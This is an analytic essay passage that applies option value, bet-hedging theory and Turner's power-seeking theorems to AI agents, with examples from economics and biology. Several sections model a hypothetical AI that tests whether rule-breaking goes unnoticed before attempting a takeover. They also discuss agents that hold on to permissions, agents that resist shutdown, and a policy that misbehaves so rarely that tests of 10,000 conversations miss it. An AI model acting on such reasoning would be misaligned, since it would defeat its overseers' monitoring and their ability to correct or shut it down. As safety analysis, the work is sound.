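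They accepted his other point. They called it independent learning when information arrives without the irreversible act, and dependent learning when only the act produces it. Under dependent learning, the argument for waiting fails. If nobody can discover the dam's payoff without building it, waiting is worth at most 9 and building now is worth 10, so the planner should build now.

Fisher and Hanemann doubted that this happens often in environmental decisions. An oil company may have to drill off the California coast to find out whether there is oil there, because the uncertainty is about the benefits of development. But when the uncertainty is about the value of what development would destroy, people usually resolve it by research. Biologists can test a plant for medical uses without clearing its habitat, and they would learn nothing about those uses by clearing it. So one has to ask what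 the decision maker is uncertain about before applying either model.

It also matters how much of the irreversible act is needed. Freeman assumed that any development at all, however small, would reveal everything. A planner could then learn from a token amount and leave the rest of the land alone. Suppose that a trial costing 5 reveals the dam's payoff after one period. The planner then gets the 18 that comes from deciding with full information, less the cost of the trial:

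18 − 5 = 13.

This beats both building now and waiting without information. For a planner who would otherwise build now, the trial is worth running if it costs less than 8.

Sometimes a decision maker can experiment in more than one direction. In *Optimal Learning on Climate Change*, van Wijnbergen and Willems (2014) argued that even people who doubt that human emissions cause global warming have a reason to experiment by cutting them. Either raising or cutting emissions would produce evidence about the cause, but an increase is irreversible.

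### When better prospects of learning don't favour caution

In economics, the irreversibility effect is the claim that a decision maker who expects to learn more will keep more flexibility today. In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) examined when this claim is true. He counted one source of information as better than another if every possible user would be at least as well off with it as with the other.

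When an irreversible choice is all-or-nothing, the prospect of more information can turn a decision to act into a decision to wait, but never the reverse. The value of acting now doesn't depend on later information, because nothing remains to be decided, while the value of waiting can't fall as that information improves. Epstein proved a similar result for a planner who can pave any share of a stretch of farmland. The planner paves less now if better information is coming, provided that the benefits in each period depend only on how much farmland is left in that period.

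The effect can fail when today's choice also changes how well off the decision maker will be later. Suppose an agent has 100 units of a resource, which it can use up now or invest in two methods. One method doubles whatever goes in, and the other loses everything. If the agent dislikes risk and never learns which is which, it divides its investment equally and gets back exactly what it put in. If it will learn in time, it gets back double. Even though using up resources now is irreversible, the prospect of learning may not make the agent hold more back.

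Let the agent's utility from consuming *c* in each period be *c*^(1 − *γ*)/(1 − *γ*), or log *c* when *γ* is 1, with no discounting. The agent's relative risk aversion, *γ*, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. Without learning, the agent holds back 50 whatever *γ* is. With learning, it holds back 67 if *γ* is 0.5, 50 if *γ* is 1, and 41 if *γ* is 2. Learning makes each unit saved more productive, which is a reason to save more. But it also makes the agent richer later, which is a reason to consume more now, and when *γ* is high the second reason is stronger. Epstein found the same ambiguity in a model of household saving.

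Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied pollutants that build up over time. Society consumes something that may prove toxic, and the later damage depends on the total consumed. Better science makes society better off on average because later consumption can be adjusted to the danger, but it also makes later consumption vary more with what scientists discover. Prudent people save against such variation. Economists measure prudence by −*v*‴/*v*″ and absolute risk aversion by −*v*″/*v*′, where *v* is the utility function and the primes mark its derivatives. Gollier and colleagues showed that better prospects of learning reduce early consumption only if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion. For the utility function above, prudence is (*γ* + 1)/*c* and absolute risk aversion is *γ*/*c*, so the condition is *γ* + 1 > 2*γ*, or *γ* <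 1. Published estimates of *γ* run from 0.1 to 100.

They then added a strict irreversibility, in which society can't remove the pollutant faster than it decays. This pushes towards caution, as Arrow and Fisher would expect. In a simulation with *γ* = 0.5, going from no learning to the highest level they considered cut early consumption from 10 to 4 without the restriction, and to less than 2 with it. With *γ* = 2 the two effects opposed each other, so somewhat better information lowered early consumption slightly, but a further improvement raised it.

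Climate policy is the best-known application. Several economists had cited Arrow and Fisher to argue that governments should cut emissions more today because they will know more later. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming doesn't meet Epstein's conditions, so his theorem can't settle the matter. In the working-paper version, they adapted an empirical model and found that, for most parameter values, governments expecting better information should cut emissions less now. Such results are possible partly because a society that has emitted too much can usually compensate by emitting less. The irreversibility restricts it only if it would later want to take greenhouse gases out of the air, which Gollier and colleagues thought rather unlikely. Spending on emission cuts may also be irreversible, which is a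 reason to delay it.

Economists still disagree about how seriously to take the exceptions. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argued that the effect holds widely, and that the real violations are special cases and probably unimportant in practice. Part of their defence relies on a new definition of flexibility. Epstein had found that a firm might buy either more or less machinery when it expects to learn about prices. Narain and colleagues defined the flexible choice as whichever amount of machinery gave the firm the wider range of possible output, and the effect held under that definition.

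Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They proved that, outside a narrow class of problems, the prospect of learning more can favor either keeping options open or giving them up. Even Arrow and Fisher's forest example has no clear answer if reversing the decision is costly instead of impossible, because the result then depends on the exact shape of the cost curve. The prediction that learning favors keeping options open is safe for a yes-or-no act that nobody can undo. For choices of degree, the effect depends on the decision maker's preferences and the cost of reversal.

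### When an artificial agent would pay to stay flexible

An agent that maximises expected reward will sacrifice some reward to keep an option for the sake of learning only if it might learn something that would change what it does. This tendency is much narrower than keeping as many options as possible. Suppose a software agent has finished a job and can either keep its access to a server, which reduces its reward by 1, or give up the access permanently. If it later hears of a fault, access would let it gain 10. It should keep the access if the chance of a fault is above 10 per cent. If it could regain access at any time by losing 2 units of reward, keeping it would save only 2 in the event of a fault, and the chance would have to be above 50 per cent. Operators can therefore weaken an agent's reason to hold on to permissions by making them easy to get back.

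The agent may learn a fact about the world or, if it is unsure of its own goals, a fact about those goals. Omohundro's chess robot doesn't expect to learn anything that would make it prefer to be off, so its quasi-option value of staying on is zero.

A good planner doesn't need a separate preference for flexibility, because a correct calculation of the value of waiting already includes what the planner will learn. According to a textbook by Freeman and others, quoted in the OECD chapter, someone who already knows how to make the best sequence of decisions "has no reason to calculate quasi-option value". In the project example with a discount factor of 0.4, waiting is worth 8, of which 4 is quasi-option value. If a designer gave the agent an extra reward of 4 for keeping the option open, it would value waiting at 12 and wait when it should build. An agent trained with such a bonus would hold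 on to options more than the economic theory predicts.

When information comes only from acting, the same reasoning favours experiments. A coding agent that isn't sure whether a change will corrupt a database can try it on a copy, which takes little effort and destroys nothing. But a dangerous agent would have reason to experiment as well. For Carlsmith's AI, finding out first whether a takeover would work raises the expected value from 0.9 to 0.931. The AI might find out through a small test, such as breaking a minor rule to see whether anyone notices. The test is worth running if it lowers the AI's expected value by less than 0.031, including the risk that its operators catch it and shut it down. Close monitoring of minor violations increases that risk. But if the test became too risky, this AI would skip it and attempt the takeover at once, since 0.9 is still more than the 0.8 it gets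 from behaving harmlessly.

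## Spreading risk across generations: bet-hedging

A planner who waits for the botanists' survey will know next year whether to build the dam, but for the seeds of a desert plant, waiting often provides no useful information. They can germinate after the first rain of the season, but there is no indication of whether more will follow, and seedlings that come up before a drought die. Many desert annuals therefore leave part of their seed dormant in the soil each year, even though some of it will rot or be eaten.

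In 1966 the biologist Dan Cohen worked out how much of its seed a plant should leave dormant. Seed dormancy has since become the best-studied case of bet-hedging in plants, according to the review *Bet-hedging and variability in plant development*. Like any bet-hedging strategy, it lowers average fitness but also makes fitness vary less, and it succeeds if the lineage does better in the long run.

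### How much seed to hold back

Cohen's model is easy to follow with simple numbers. Suppose that good and bad years are equally likely. A seed that germinates leaves 4 seeds in a good year and none in a bad one. A seed that stays dormant survives until the next year with probability 0.9, whatever the weather. If a fraction *g* of the seeds germinates every year, a good year multiplies the number of seeds by

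4*g* + 0.9(1 − *g*) = 0.9 + 3.1*g*,

and a bad year multiplies it by 0.9(1 − *g*).

The average of these two factors is highest, at 2, when every seed germinates. But a lineage whose seeds all germinate dies out in the first bad year. After ten years the average number of descendants per seed is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, because each seed has a 1 in 1,024 chance of having about a million descendants and otherwise has none.

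The average misleads because growth multiplies. A population that doubles and then halves is back where it started, although the average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25. Over many years, about half of them good, the typical growth factor per year is the geometric mean, here the square root of the two factors multiplied together:

*G* = √[(0.9 + 3.1*g*) × 0.9(1 − *g*)].

| Share germinating | Good year | Bad year | Average | Geometric mean |
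|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 1.52 | 0.72 | 1.12 | 1.05 |
| 35% | 1.99 | 0.59 | 1.29 | 1.08 |
| 60% | 2.76 | 0.36 | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 4.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The best share of seed to germinate is about 35 per cent, which multiplies the lineage by about 1.08 a year, or roughly 1,800-fold in a typical century. A plant that germinated 60 per cent of its seed would have more descendants on average, but its lineage would typically shrink very slightly.

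Biologists call the geometric mean of a lineage's growth factors its geometric mean fitness. Maximising it is the same as maximising the average logarithm of the growth factor. The logarithm rises more slowly as the growth factor increases, so a drop in a bad year lowers the average more than an equally large improvement in a good year raises it. A single growth factor of zero ends the lineage, however much it grew before.

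### Playing safe and mixing types

A lineage can reduce its variation in two ways. Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, illustrated them with an older example of annual plants in a place where half the years are dry and half are wet. The numbers are relative reproductive success:

| Type of plant | Dry year | Wet year | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-year specialist | 1 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.762 |
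| Wet-year specialist | 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.775 |
| Generalist | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Mixture of specialists | 0.776 | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.795 |

The generalist is a conservative bet-hedger because each plant does moderately well in any year. It eventually replaces either specialist, even though it has the lowest average in the table. The mixture is a diversified bet-hedger. Each of its seeds becomes a dry-year specialist with probability 0.44 and a wet-year specialist otherwise, so some of every plant's seeds suit the weather. Cohen's dormant seeds are also diversified, because seeds from the same plant do different things in the same year.

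Starrfelt and Kokko put both methods into one approximate formula:

*G* ≈ *μ* − *ρσ*²/(2*μ*).

Here *μ* is average success, *σ*² is the variance of an individual's success, and *ρ* is the correlation between the successes of relatives in the same year. Conservative bet-hedgers reduce *σ*² and diversified ones reduce *ρ*. All wet-year specialists thrive or fail together, so *ρ* is 1 and *G* ≈ 0.8 − 0.04/1.6 = 0.775. In the mixture, an individual's variance is slightly higher, at about 0.042, but the correlation between relatives falls to about 0.01. A lineage can also combine the two methods.

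Hedging gains almost nothing if the correlation between individuals' reproductive success is already low. Suppose a bird can lay two eggs in one nest or one egg in each of two nests, and each nest has an independent 50 per cent chance of flooding. Either way, an average of one chick survives. Using two nests reduces the variance from 1 to 0.5, but in a large population the single-nest mothers who lose both eggs are balanced by those who raise two chicks. By Starrfelt and Kokko's formula for finite populations, the second nest is worth building in a population of 1,000 only if building it reduces the average number of surviving chicks per mother by less than 0.0005.

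This result assumes that everyone competes with everyone else. Overton and Sharkey (2021), in *Evolutionary bet-hedging in structured populations*, modelled populations in which only an individual's neighbours can fill its place when it dies. When each individual has few neighbours, good and bad luck don't average out, so hedging against individual accidents can evolve however large the population is.

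The number of gambles an animal takes between one round of reproduction and the next also matters. *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* (Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen, 2019) reports simulations in which animals chose between a safe payoff of 1.8 and a risky one of either 0.2 or 3.8, which averages 2. The populations evolved to play safe when each animal chose once in its life and all the risky choices succeeded or failed together. Almost all populations evolved to take the risk when each animal added up the payoffs from ten choices, even if the outcomes were perfectly correlated. When the correlation was 0.25 or less, populations evolved to take the risk however few choices each animal had.

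### Why dormancy is not option value

Some caution is insurance rather than bet-hedging. A small bird in winter needs fat to survive the night, but extra weight makes it slower to escape predators. When temperatures are less predictable, it carries more fat. *Short-term insurance versus long-term bet-hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* (Haaland, Wright and colleagues, 2018) calls this insurance because too little fat is much worse than too much, so the extra fat raises the bird's own average success. It becomes bet-hedging only if the bird carries more fat than would maximize its average success and its lineage gains from the reduced variation in success.

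Organisms can also respond to cues, which biologists call plasticity. If a cue perfectly predicted each year's conditions, all the seeds of Cohen's plant could germinate in good years and none in bad ones. The population would then multiply by an average of √(4 × 0.9) = 1.90 a year, compared with 1.08 for the best fixed share. Real environments are partly predictable, so Simons (2014) expected organisms to evolve plasticity and bet-hedging together.

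Without a forecast, a dormant seed keeps the possibility of germinating later but learns nothing from the delay, so its quasi-option value is zero. Waiting a year lowers the individual seed's average yield from 2 seeds to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The firm in the project example also loses by waiting when it learns nothing. Dormancy benefits the seed's lineage rather than the seed itself. Anyone who observed only the dormancy could easily mistake it for waiting to learn.

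### Kelly's gambler

Gamblers who keep betting their winnings face a similar problem. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (Tal and Tran, 2020) describes John Kelly's 1956 solution. Suppose that two horses are equally likely to win, and that a bookmaker pays back three times a winning bet on the first horse and twice a winning bet on the second. A gambler who wants the highest average wealth should put everything on the first horse, for an average return of 1.5 times the stake per race, but will lose everything the first time that horse loses. Kelly proposed maximising the long-run growth rate instead. To do this, a gambler who stakes all their money in every race should divide it in proportion to each horse's chance of winning, whatever the odds. Here that means betting half on each horse, which multiplies the money by 1.5 if the first horse wins and by 1 if the second wins, or by about 1.22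 per race in the long run.

Kelly's method also measures the value of information. A perfect tip lets the gambler bet everything on the winner, so the money is multiplied by 3 or 2 in each race. The geometric mean is 2.45, exactly twice the growth factor without the tip. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and each bit a tip removes doubles the growth factor per race.

The plant's case is less tidy, because a dormant seed mostly survives in either kind of year. Its best germination share is 35 per cent, although half the years are good. A perfect forecast multiplies its growth by 1.76 instead of 2. If growth is measured by average yield, the same forecast raises it only from 2 to 2.45, a factor of about 1.2. Information is worth proportionally more to a lineage that has to survive every year than to someone who cares only about the average.

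Even Kelly's rule allows large temporary losses. Many gamblers consider it too risky and bet only a fraction of what it recommends.

### Evidence from deserts and laboratories

If a germinated seed in Cohen's model yielded 3.5 or 0.5 seeds instead of 4 or 0, the average would still be 2, but the best share of seeds to germinate would rise from 35 to about 95 per cent. The theory therefore predicts that plants with more variable success will keep more seed dormant. The ecologist Lawrence Venable tested this with 22 years of records on 10 species of desert annuals. He measured success as the chance that a seedling survives to reproduce, multiplied by the number of seeds a survivor produces. Species whose success varied more from year to year had lower average germination. According to a summary by the Desert Laboratory in Arizona, these species were also more sensitive to differences in rainfall.

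The long record is valuable because researchers rarely have data on the fluctuations that matter. But ten species are a small sample, and they may differ in other ways that affect germination. The comparison supports the direction of Cohen's prediction more strongly than his exact fractions.

Researchers have watched a hedging strategy evolve in bacteria. Rainey, Beaumont and colleagues (2011) reviewed their experiment in *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria*. They had grown 12 lines of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* alternately in still and shaken broth, for three days at a time. After each round, they spread the cells on plates and started the next round from a single colony that looked different from that round's founder. By the ninth round, two of the 12 lines had evolved cells that switched at random between two forms, one with a thick capsule and one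 mostly without. In the line whose genetics they studied most closely, the switcher had accumulated nine mutations, and the last one alone was enough to cause switching.

The experiment shows that random switching can evolve quickly where it did not exist before. But the experimenters removed whichever type was common, which is more like an immune system attacking bacteria it recognizes than like unpredictable weather. Starting each round from one colony also removed much of the usual disadvantage of producing badly adapted offspring. Rainey and colleagues thought these two conditions explained the result, but acknowledged that the experiment had not proved it. Later simulations suggested that being different matters more than being well adapted in such conditions.

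Some bacteria hedge with very few of their cells. In a fast-growing population of *E. coli*, about one cell in a million is a dormant "persister" that can survive an antibiotic, according to *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals*.

*Bet Hedging in Yeast by Heterogeneous, Age-Correlated Expression of a Stress Protectant* lists some conditions that most researchers accept for a convincing demonstration of bet-hedging: the individuals must be genetically identical, they must be able to switch back and forth between phenotypes, and the environment must change too unpredictably for sensing it to be worthwhile. Few studies meet all of these conditions. In a 2011 review, the biologist Andrew Simons found plausible bet-hedging traits in more than 100 studies across 16 phyla, but most offered only weaker kinds of evidence. Variation among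 offspring is easy to find, and researchers often call it bet-hedging without showing that it lowers average fitness and raises geometric mean fitness.

### When the geometric mean gives the wrong answer

The geometric mean describes very large populations over very long times. Proulx and Day warned in 2001 that it gives an incomplete picture of evolution in finite populations, and more recent work has found cases where it predicts the wrong winner. In *Beyond the (geometric) mean*, Weissman, Raynes and Weinreich (2024) simulated competition between hedgers and non-hedgers and found that the same hedging strategy could be harmful in a small population and beneficial in a larger one. These reversals occurred at realistic values for an annual poppy and for *Salmonella* bacteria.

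A higher geometric mean doesn't guarantee a better chance of survival. In *Geometric-Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long-Term Survival Probability*, Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025) simulated populations that started with 100 individuals. A specialist strategy had a growth factor of 0.6 or 1.0 each generation, with equal probability, for a geometric mean of 0.775. A hedging strategy had a growth factor of 0.8 or 0.79, also with equal probability, for a geometric mean of 0.795. Hedgers were more likely to survive for the first 30 generations, but after about 40, specialists were more likely to survive.

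The reversal occurred because both populations were shrinking. A population in steady decline goes extinct at a fairly predictable time, while one in variable decline sometimes gets a lucky run of good years. Hardly any populations lasted long enough for the difference to matter, and Okabe and colleagues needed a million simulations to measure it. In another of their examples, which included an option that allowed growth, spreading offspring across two habitats improved survival, much as the geometric mean predicts. They still consider the geometric mean a useful guide.

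Tal and Tran reached a more favourable conclusion about competition over a limited time. They imagined two lineages competing to be the larger at a fixed date without first going extinct. If both use Kelly's strategy and the risk of extinction is low, neither can improve its chances by switching to another strategy, whatever the date.

Rare disasters are a bigger problem for the theory. Stearns (2000) noted that risk-takers can outcompete cautious types for hundreds or even thousands of generations if very bad years are unlikely to come soon. In *Alternative responses to rare selection events are differentially vulnerable to changes*, Haaland and Botero (2019) simulated birds that nest in reeds, where high nests are safe from floods but more exposed to predators. The birds evolved to nest high when floods were frequent and widespread and each bird had few chances to breed. When floods were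 rare, low-nesting birds often took over between them, and the next flood could then wipe out the population.

### An agent trained on expected reward

Reinforcement learning, a standard way to train AI agents, adjusts an agent's behaviour to increase its expected reward, which is the arithmetic mean of total reward over possible runs. *A Model of the Effect of Uncertainty*, about development in the worm *C. elegans*, makes the point that hedging never makes sense if a population's value is the sum of its members' values. Expected reward adds up runs in the same way, so a large success in one run can compensate for ruin in many others.

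Suppose an agent manages Cohen's seeds and receives a reward of 1 for each seed that exists after ten years. Full germination has an expected reward of 1,024 per starting seed, while germinating 35 per cent has one of about 13. The agent should therefore germinate everything, although this leaves no seeds in 1,023 runs out of 1,024. Training averages the reward across runs, even though growth multiplies within each run. If the designer instead rewarded the logarithm of the final number of seeds, the agent should germinate 35 per cent.

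In practice, training might not find the reckless strategy. If the agent tried full germination in 100 runs, there would be about a 91 per cent chance that every run ended with nothing, and the agent would probably learn to do something else. It would then look like a hedger because it had never seen the jackpot, and its caution would disappear with more data or a more common jackpot.

The theory therefore gives no reason to expect training on expected reward to produce bet-hedging for its own sake. An agent may still avoid risk because the reward function penalises failure heavily, but this is like the bird's insurance, not bet-hedging. It also makes no difference to such an agent whether its copies all fail together. Carlsmith's AI, with its 90 per cent chance of success, would attempt a takeover even if failure meant that every copy would be deleted, provided the value it places on failure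 already included that loss.

### Selection among copied AI systems

Developers and users also select among finished systems, keeping and copying those that do well and abandoning the others. A system's policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation, then plays a role somewhat like a genotype's. All copies of a model share its weaknesses, so a single flaw can affect them all at once. If success also brings proportionally more copies, both conditions for bet-hedging hold.

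Suppose that the use of a bold policy grows by 50 per cent in a normal quarter, but that there is a 10 per cent chance each quarter of a failure that makes nine-tenths of its users leave. The use of a cautious policy grows by 20 per cent every quarter. The bold policy has the higher average growth factor, 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.36 against 1.2. If failures affected users independently, it would win. If they affect everyone together, its geometric mean is only

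1.5^0.9 × 0.1^0.1 ≈ 1.14,

and the cautious policy wins in the long run. The long run may be too long to matter, though. There is a 59 per cent chance that no failure happens in the first five quarters, by which time use of the bold policy has grown 7.6-fold and use of the cautious one 2.5-fold.

Haaland and colleagues' results on repeated choices further weaken the case for hedging. A deployed model may make millions of decisions before anyone chooses its successor, so its ordinary mistakes will largely average out. Selection would favour caution only about failures that many copies share, such as a security hole or a scandal that leads to a recall. Developers who choose the next model by its average test score are also selecting for the arithmetic mean rather than the geometric mean.

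In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks argued that natural selection operates on any systems that compete and vary, and that it will tend to favour AIs that pursue their own interests with little regard for people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on that paper, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at people's expense. An AI could have such a trait without any selfish motive, for example if it helps people build more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to understand.

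In *The selfish machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied that AI development so far resembles the domestication of animals more than natural selection. People choose which systems to copy, and may choose obedient ones. Boudry and Friederich agreed that AIs that reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous.

Bet-hedging theory doesn't settle this dispute, but it shows that both sides need to estimate how likely people are to withdraw every copy of an AI after discovering selfish behaviour in one. If that happened, selfish behaviour could lose out even if it brought the AI more influence on average. People would have to detect the behaviour, trace it to the policy and remove the policy nearly everywhere. If they punish only the copy they catch, the losses are nearly independent and the policy with the higher average wins. Accepting shutdown may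 be the safest way for the lineage to avoid total removal where people control the copying, but resisting shutdown may be safer where AIs copy themselves.

A successful takeover also differs from a plant's yearly gamble because it would end the competition. A policy that attempts a takeover once doesn't have to survive the same risk repeatedly, so its geometric mean over many rounds is a poor guide to whether it wins.

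Hedging isn't necessarily good for people, either. A diversified policy might behave well in almost every conversation and badly in a few chosen at random. If it misbehaved as rarely as *E. coli* produces persisters, a test of 10,000 conversations would have only about a 1 per cent chance of detecting the misbehaviour. There is no evidence so far that selection has produced such a policy. Mixing behaviours also would not spread the risk if discovering one bad conversation led to the withdrawal of every copy.

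A conservative policy would be easier to live with, but it could lose its advantage if shared failures became rare. *The evolution of bet-hedging adaptations to rare scenarios* likewise argues that selection may be too weak to adapt organisms to conditions they seldom meet. Developers who want cautious systems would then have to test for shared failures deliberately, because years of trouble-free use would mostly favor bold systems.

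## Counting reachable outcomes: the power-seeking theorems

Working out how long a firm should wait, or how much seed a plant should hold back, requires knowing what counts as success. An engineer predicting how a new AI agent will behave may not know that. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and four colleagues fixed the agent's environment but not its reward function, and asked which actions would be best under most of the reward functions it might have. They assumed that the agent always acts optimally.

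### Eight states and three choices

Their main example has eight states. The agent starts at a junction. It can shut down, which puts it in a state it can never leave. It can go left, through an entrance, into a room with two states, where it can stay in one state indefinitely but only pass through the other. Or it can go right, through another entrance, into a room where it can stay in either of two states or move between them. It can't return to the junction.

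Turner and colleagues describe what an agent can do by its visit distributions, which list how often the agent will be in each state if it follows a particular policy. Later visits are discounted in the same way as later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in one state forever counts as 10 visits, so an agent that has shut down makes 10 visits to the shutdown state and none to any other. An agent in the left-hand room can make 10 visits to the state where it can stay, or it can alternate and make about 5.3 visits to that state and 4.7 to the other. In the right-hand room it can stay where it is, move to the other state and stay there, or alternate. The value of a policy is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by its number of visits.

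### POWER

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure the power of a state *s* by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *γ* is the discount factor, and *V*(*s*) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the starting state, because the agent cannot control where it starts. The factor in front converts the total, which would otherwise grow without limit as *γ* approached 1, into an average per period.

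Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent that has shut down gets the same reward forever, and on average that reward is 1/2, so the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2. In the right-hand room, the agent can settle in the better of two states. The larger of two such numbers averages 2/3, so the POWER there is 2/3. With *n* states to choose from, it would be *n*/(*n* + 1). The left-hand room's POWER is between 1/2 and 2/3, at about 0.59 when the discount factor is 0.9.

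These figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. If shutdown were the only state that ever earned a reward, it would have the highest POWER.

A very patient agent gains or loses much POWER only by taking steps that it can't easily undo. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step, the two states' POWER differs by at most 1 − *γ*, which is close to zero for a very patient agent. Irreversibility matters in a similar way to the government that decides whether to build Arrow and Fisher's dam. But POWER averages over goals the agent might have, while quasi-option value averages over facts a decision maker might learn.

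Turner and colleagues preferred POWER to empowerment, Klyubin and colleagues' measure, because empowerment requires choosing an arbitrary number of steps to look ahead. In one of their examples, a state's empowerment depends on whether that number is odd or even.

### What "most reward functions" means

There are infinitely many reward functions, so one can't count those that favour an action. Turner and colleagues count relabellings instead. They take one reward function and reassign its numbers to the states in every possible way.

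Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrated this with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose he values the three outcomes at 10, 5 and 0 in some order:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
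| 10 | 5 | 0 | Die |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Die |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Survive |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Survive |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Survive |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Survive |

Survival is best in four of the six cases. The same holds for any three different numbers, because whenever death has the highest value, swapping that value with either the cherry's or the apple's makes survival best.

In the 2021 paper, "most reward functions favour *a* over *b*" means that, for every reward function, at least as many relabellings favour *a* as favour *b*. This sense of "most" is weak because it allows ties. The theorems also give conditions under which, for at least some reward functions, more relabellings favour *a* than favour *b*.

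Turner and colleagues say that their results don't depend on uncertainty about the reward function. Suppose an engineer knows that Pac-Man values the ghost at 10, the cherry at 5 and the apple at 0. The theorem still applies, because it is about all six ways of assigning these values to the three outcomes, and four of them favour survival. The known assignment is one of the other two, so this Pac-Man should still run into the ghost.

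Forecasting from the theorem requires an assumption about which arrangement the agent is likely to have. The simplest is that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. All arrangements are then equally likely, so the share of them that favours an action is the probability that the action is best. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's blog post explaining the theory, applies this to a position in tic-tac-toe. Five of the possible moves end the game, and a sixth leaves five other final positions within reach. If the final positions have random rewards and the player is very patient, the sixth move is best with a probability of 50 per cent and each of the others with a probability of 10 per cent.

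### When keeping options open tends to be best

The paper's proposition on keeping options open compares two actions in the same state. It requires the visit distributions available after one action, *a*, to contain a copy of those available after the other, *b*. This means that one can swap the labels of some pairs of states and turn everything the agent could do after *b* into something it could do after *a*. Two results follow, each with a further condition:

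- If the agent can't return to its starting state after *b*, then *a* leads to at least as much POWER under most reward functions.
- If the agent can reach the states that follow *a* and *b* only by choosing one of those actions at the start, then *a* is optimal at least as often as *b* under most reward functions.

Both hold at every discount factor. In the example with eight states, going right meets all the conditions when compared with going left, because in the right-hand room the agent can do everything it could do in the left-hand one and can also stay in the room's second state. Turner and colleagues admit that few environments have such exact symmetries.

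The proposition doesn't cover the choice between going right and shutting down, because an agent that goes right has to pass through the entrance first, while one that shuts down is in its final state immediately. The paper's result on shutdown therefore concerns agents that maximise their average reward per period over an infinite future, for which rewards along the way don't matter. If such an agent could stay forever in any of two or more states, then for each of those states, most reward functions make it at least as good to end up somewhere else. Shutdown is one such state, and an agent that enters it can't leave, so the agent tends to avoid it altogether.

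The proof does not rely on anything specific to being switched off. The same result implies that a robot will tend not to stay in the exact centre of a room forever, although it may stop there for a while.

Thorstad describes agents as tending to avoid shutdown at every discount factor, which is more than Turner and colleagues proved. The agent's patience matters. If we remove the left-hand room from the example and assign the rewards 16, 15, 13, 9 and 1 to the remaining five states, an agent that maximises average reward prefers shutdown in 40 of the 120 possible arrangements, while an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 prefers it in 70. At that discount factor, the entrance counts for half the value of going right, so a low reward there is enough to make the agent prefer shutdown.

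Agents don't always do best by seeking POWER. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the second is optimal with probability 2/3. They call the first action a detour. An airport with flights to three cities gives travellers more options than one with flights to only two of those cities, but most travellers may still be better off at the smaller airport if it gets them to their destination sooner.

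### Agents that fall short of the optimum

An optimal agent knows everything about its environment, which gives some odd results. For instance, an optimal agent has the power to win the lottery, because some policy picks the winning ticket. Turner and Tadepalli wanted a theory that also covered agents with ordinary limitations.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" replaces the assumption of optimality with a property called retargetability. Any decision procedure has settings, such as the reward function on which developers train an agent. Suppose that, whenever the settings lead the agent to an outcome in a set *A*, one can rearrange them in *n* different ways that each lead to an outcome in another set, *B*. If all these rearrangements are permissible and no two of them produce the same settings, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to *B* as to *A*.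 For Pac-Man, *A* contains only death and *B* contains the cherry and the apple, so *n* is 2.

Many procedures are retargetable, though an agent that always dies, whatever its settings, is not. Turner and Tadepalli's examples of retargetable procedures include one that takes a number from 1 to 6 and dies only if the number is 1, and another that picks one of the three outcomes at random. The theorem therefore implies very little about motives. An agent that chooses at random "tends to seek power" only because survival leads to more of the outcomes.

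The property matters more for learning systems. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a temple and collects items such as keys and swords. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to find its way out of the first room, so no reward for items elsewhere can make it leave. If a better algorithm can explore three more rooms but trains an agent to stay in the first room and take the key, the key must carry a higher reward than the sword in another room. If the designer swaps the two rewards, the algorithm will train an agent that leaves to fetch the sword.

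Turner and Tadepalli speculated that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because a method's usefulness depends largely on whether developers can point it at different tasks. If so, the tendency to seek power would grow as training methods improve. They thought the only reason agents in 2022 weren't dangerous in this way was that they couldn't learn the long sequences of actions needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes. They also said the theorem gives no cause for concern if the AI's goals agree with human interests, if its decisions aren't retargetable, or if they are retargetable only between immediate actions and not between final outcomes.

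### Agents that have learned a goal

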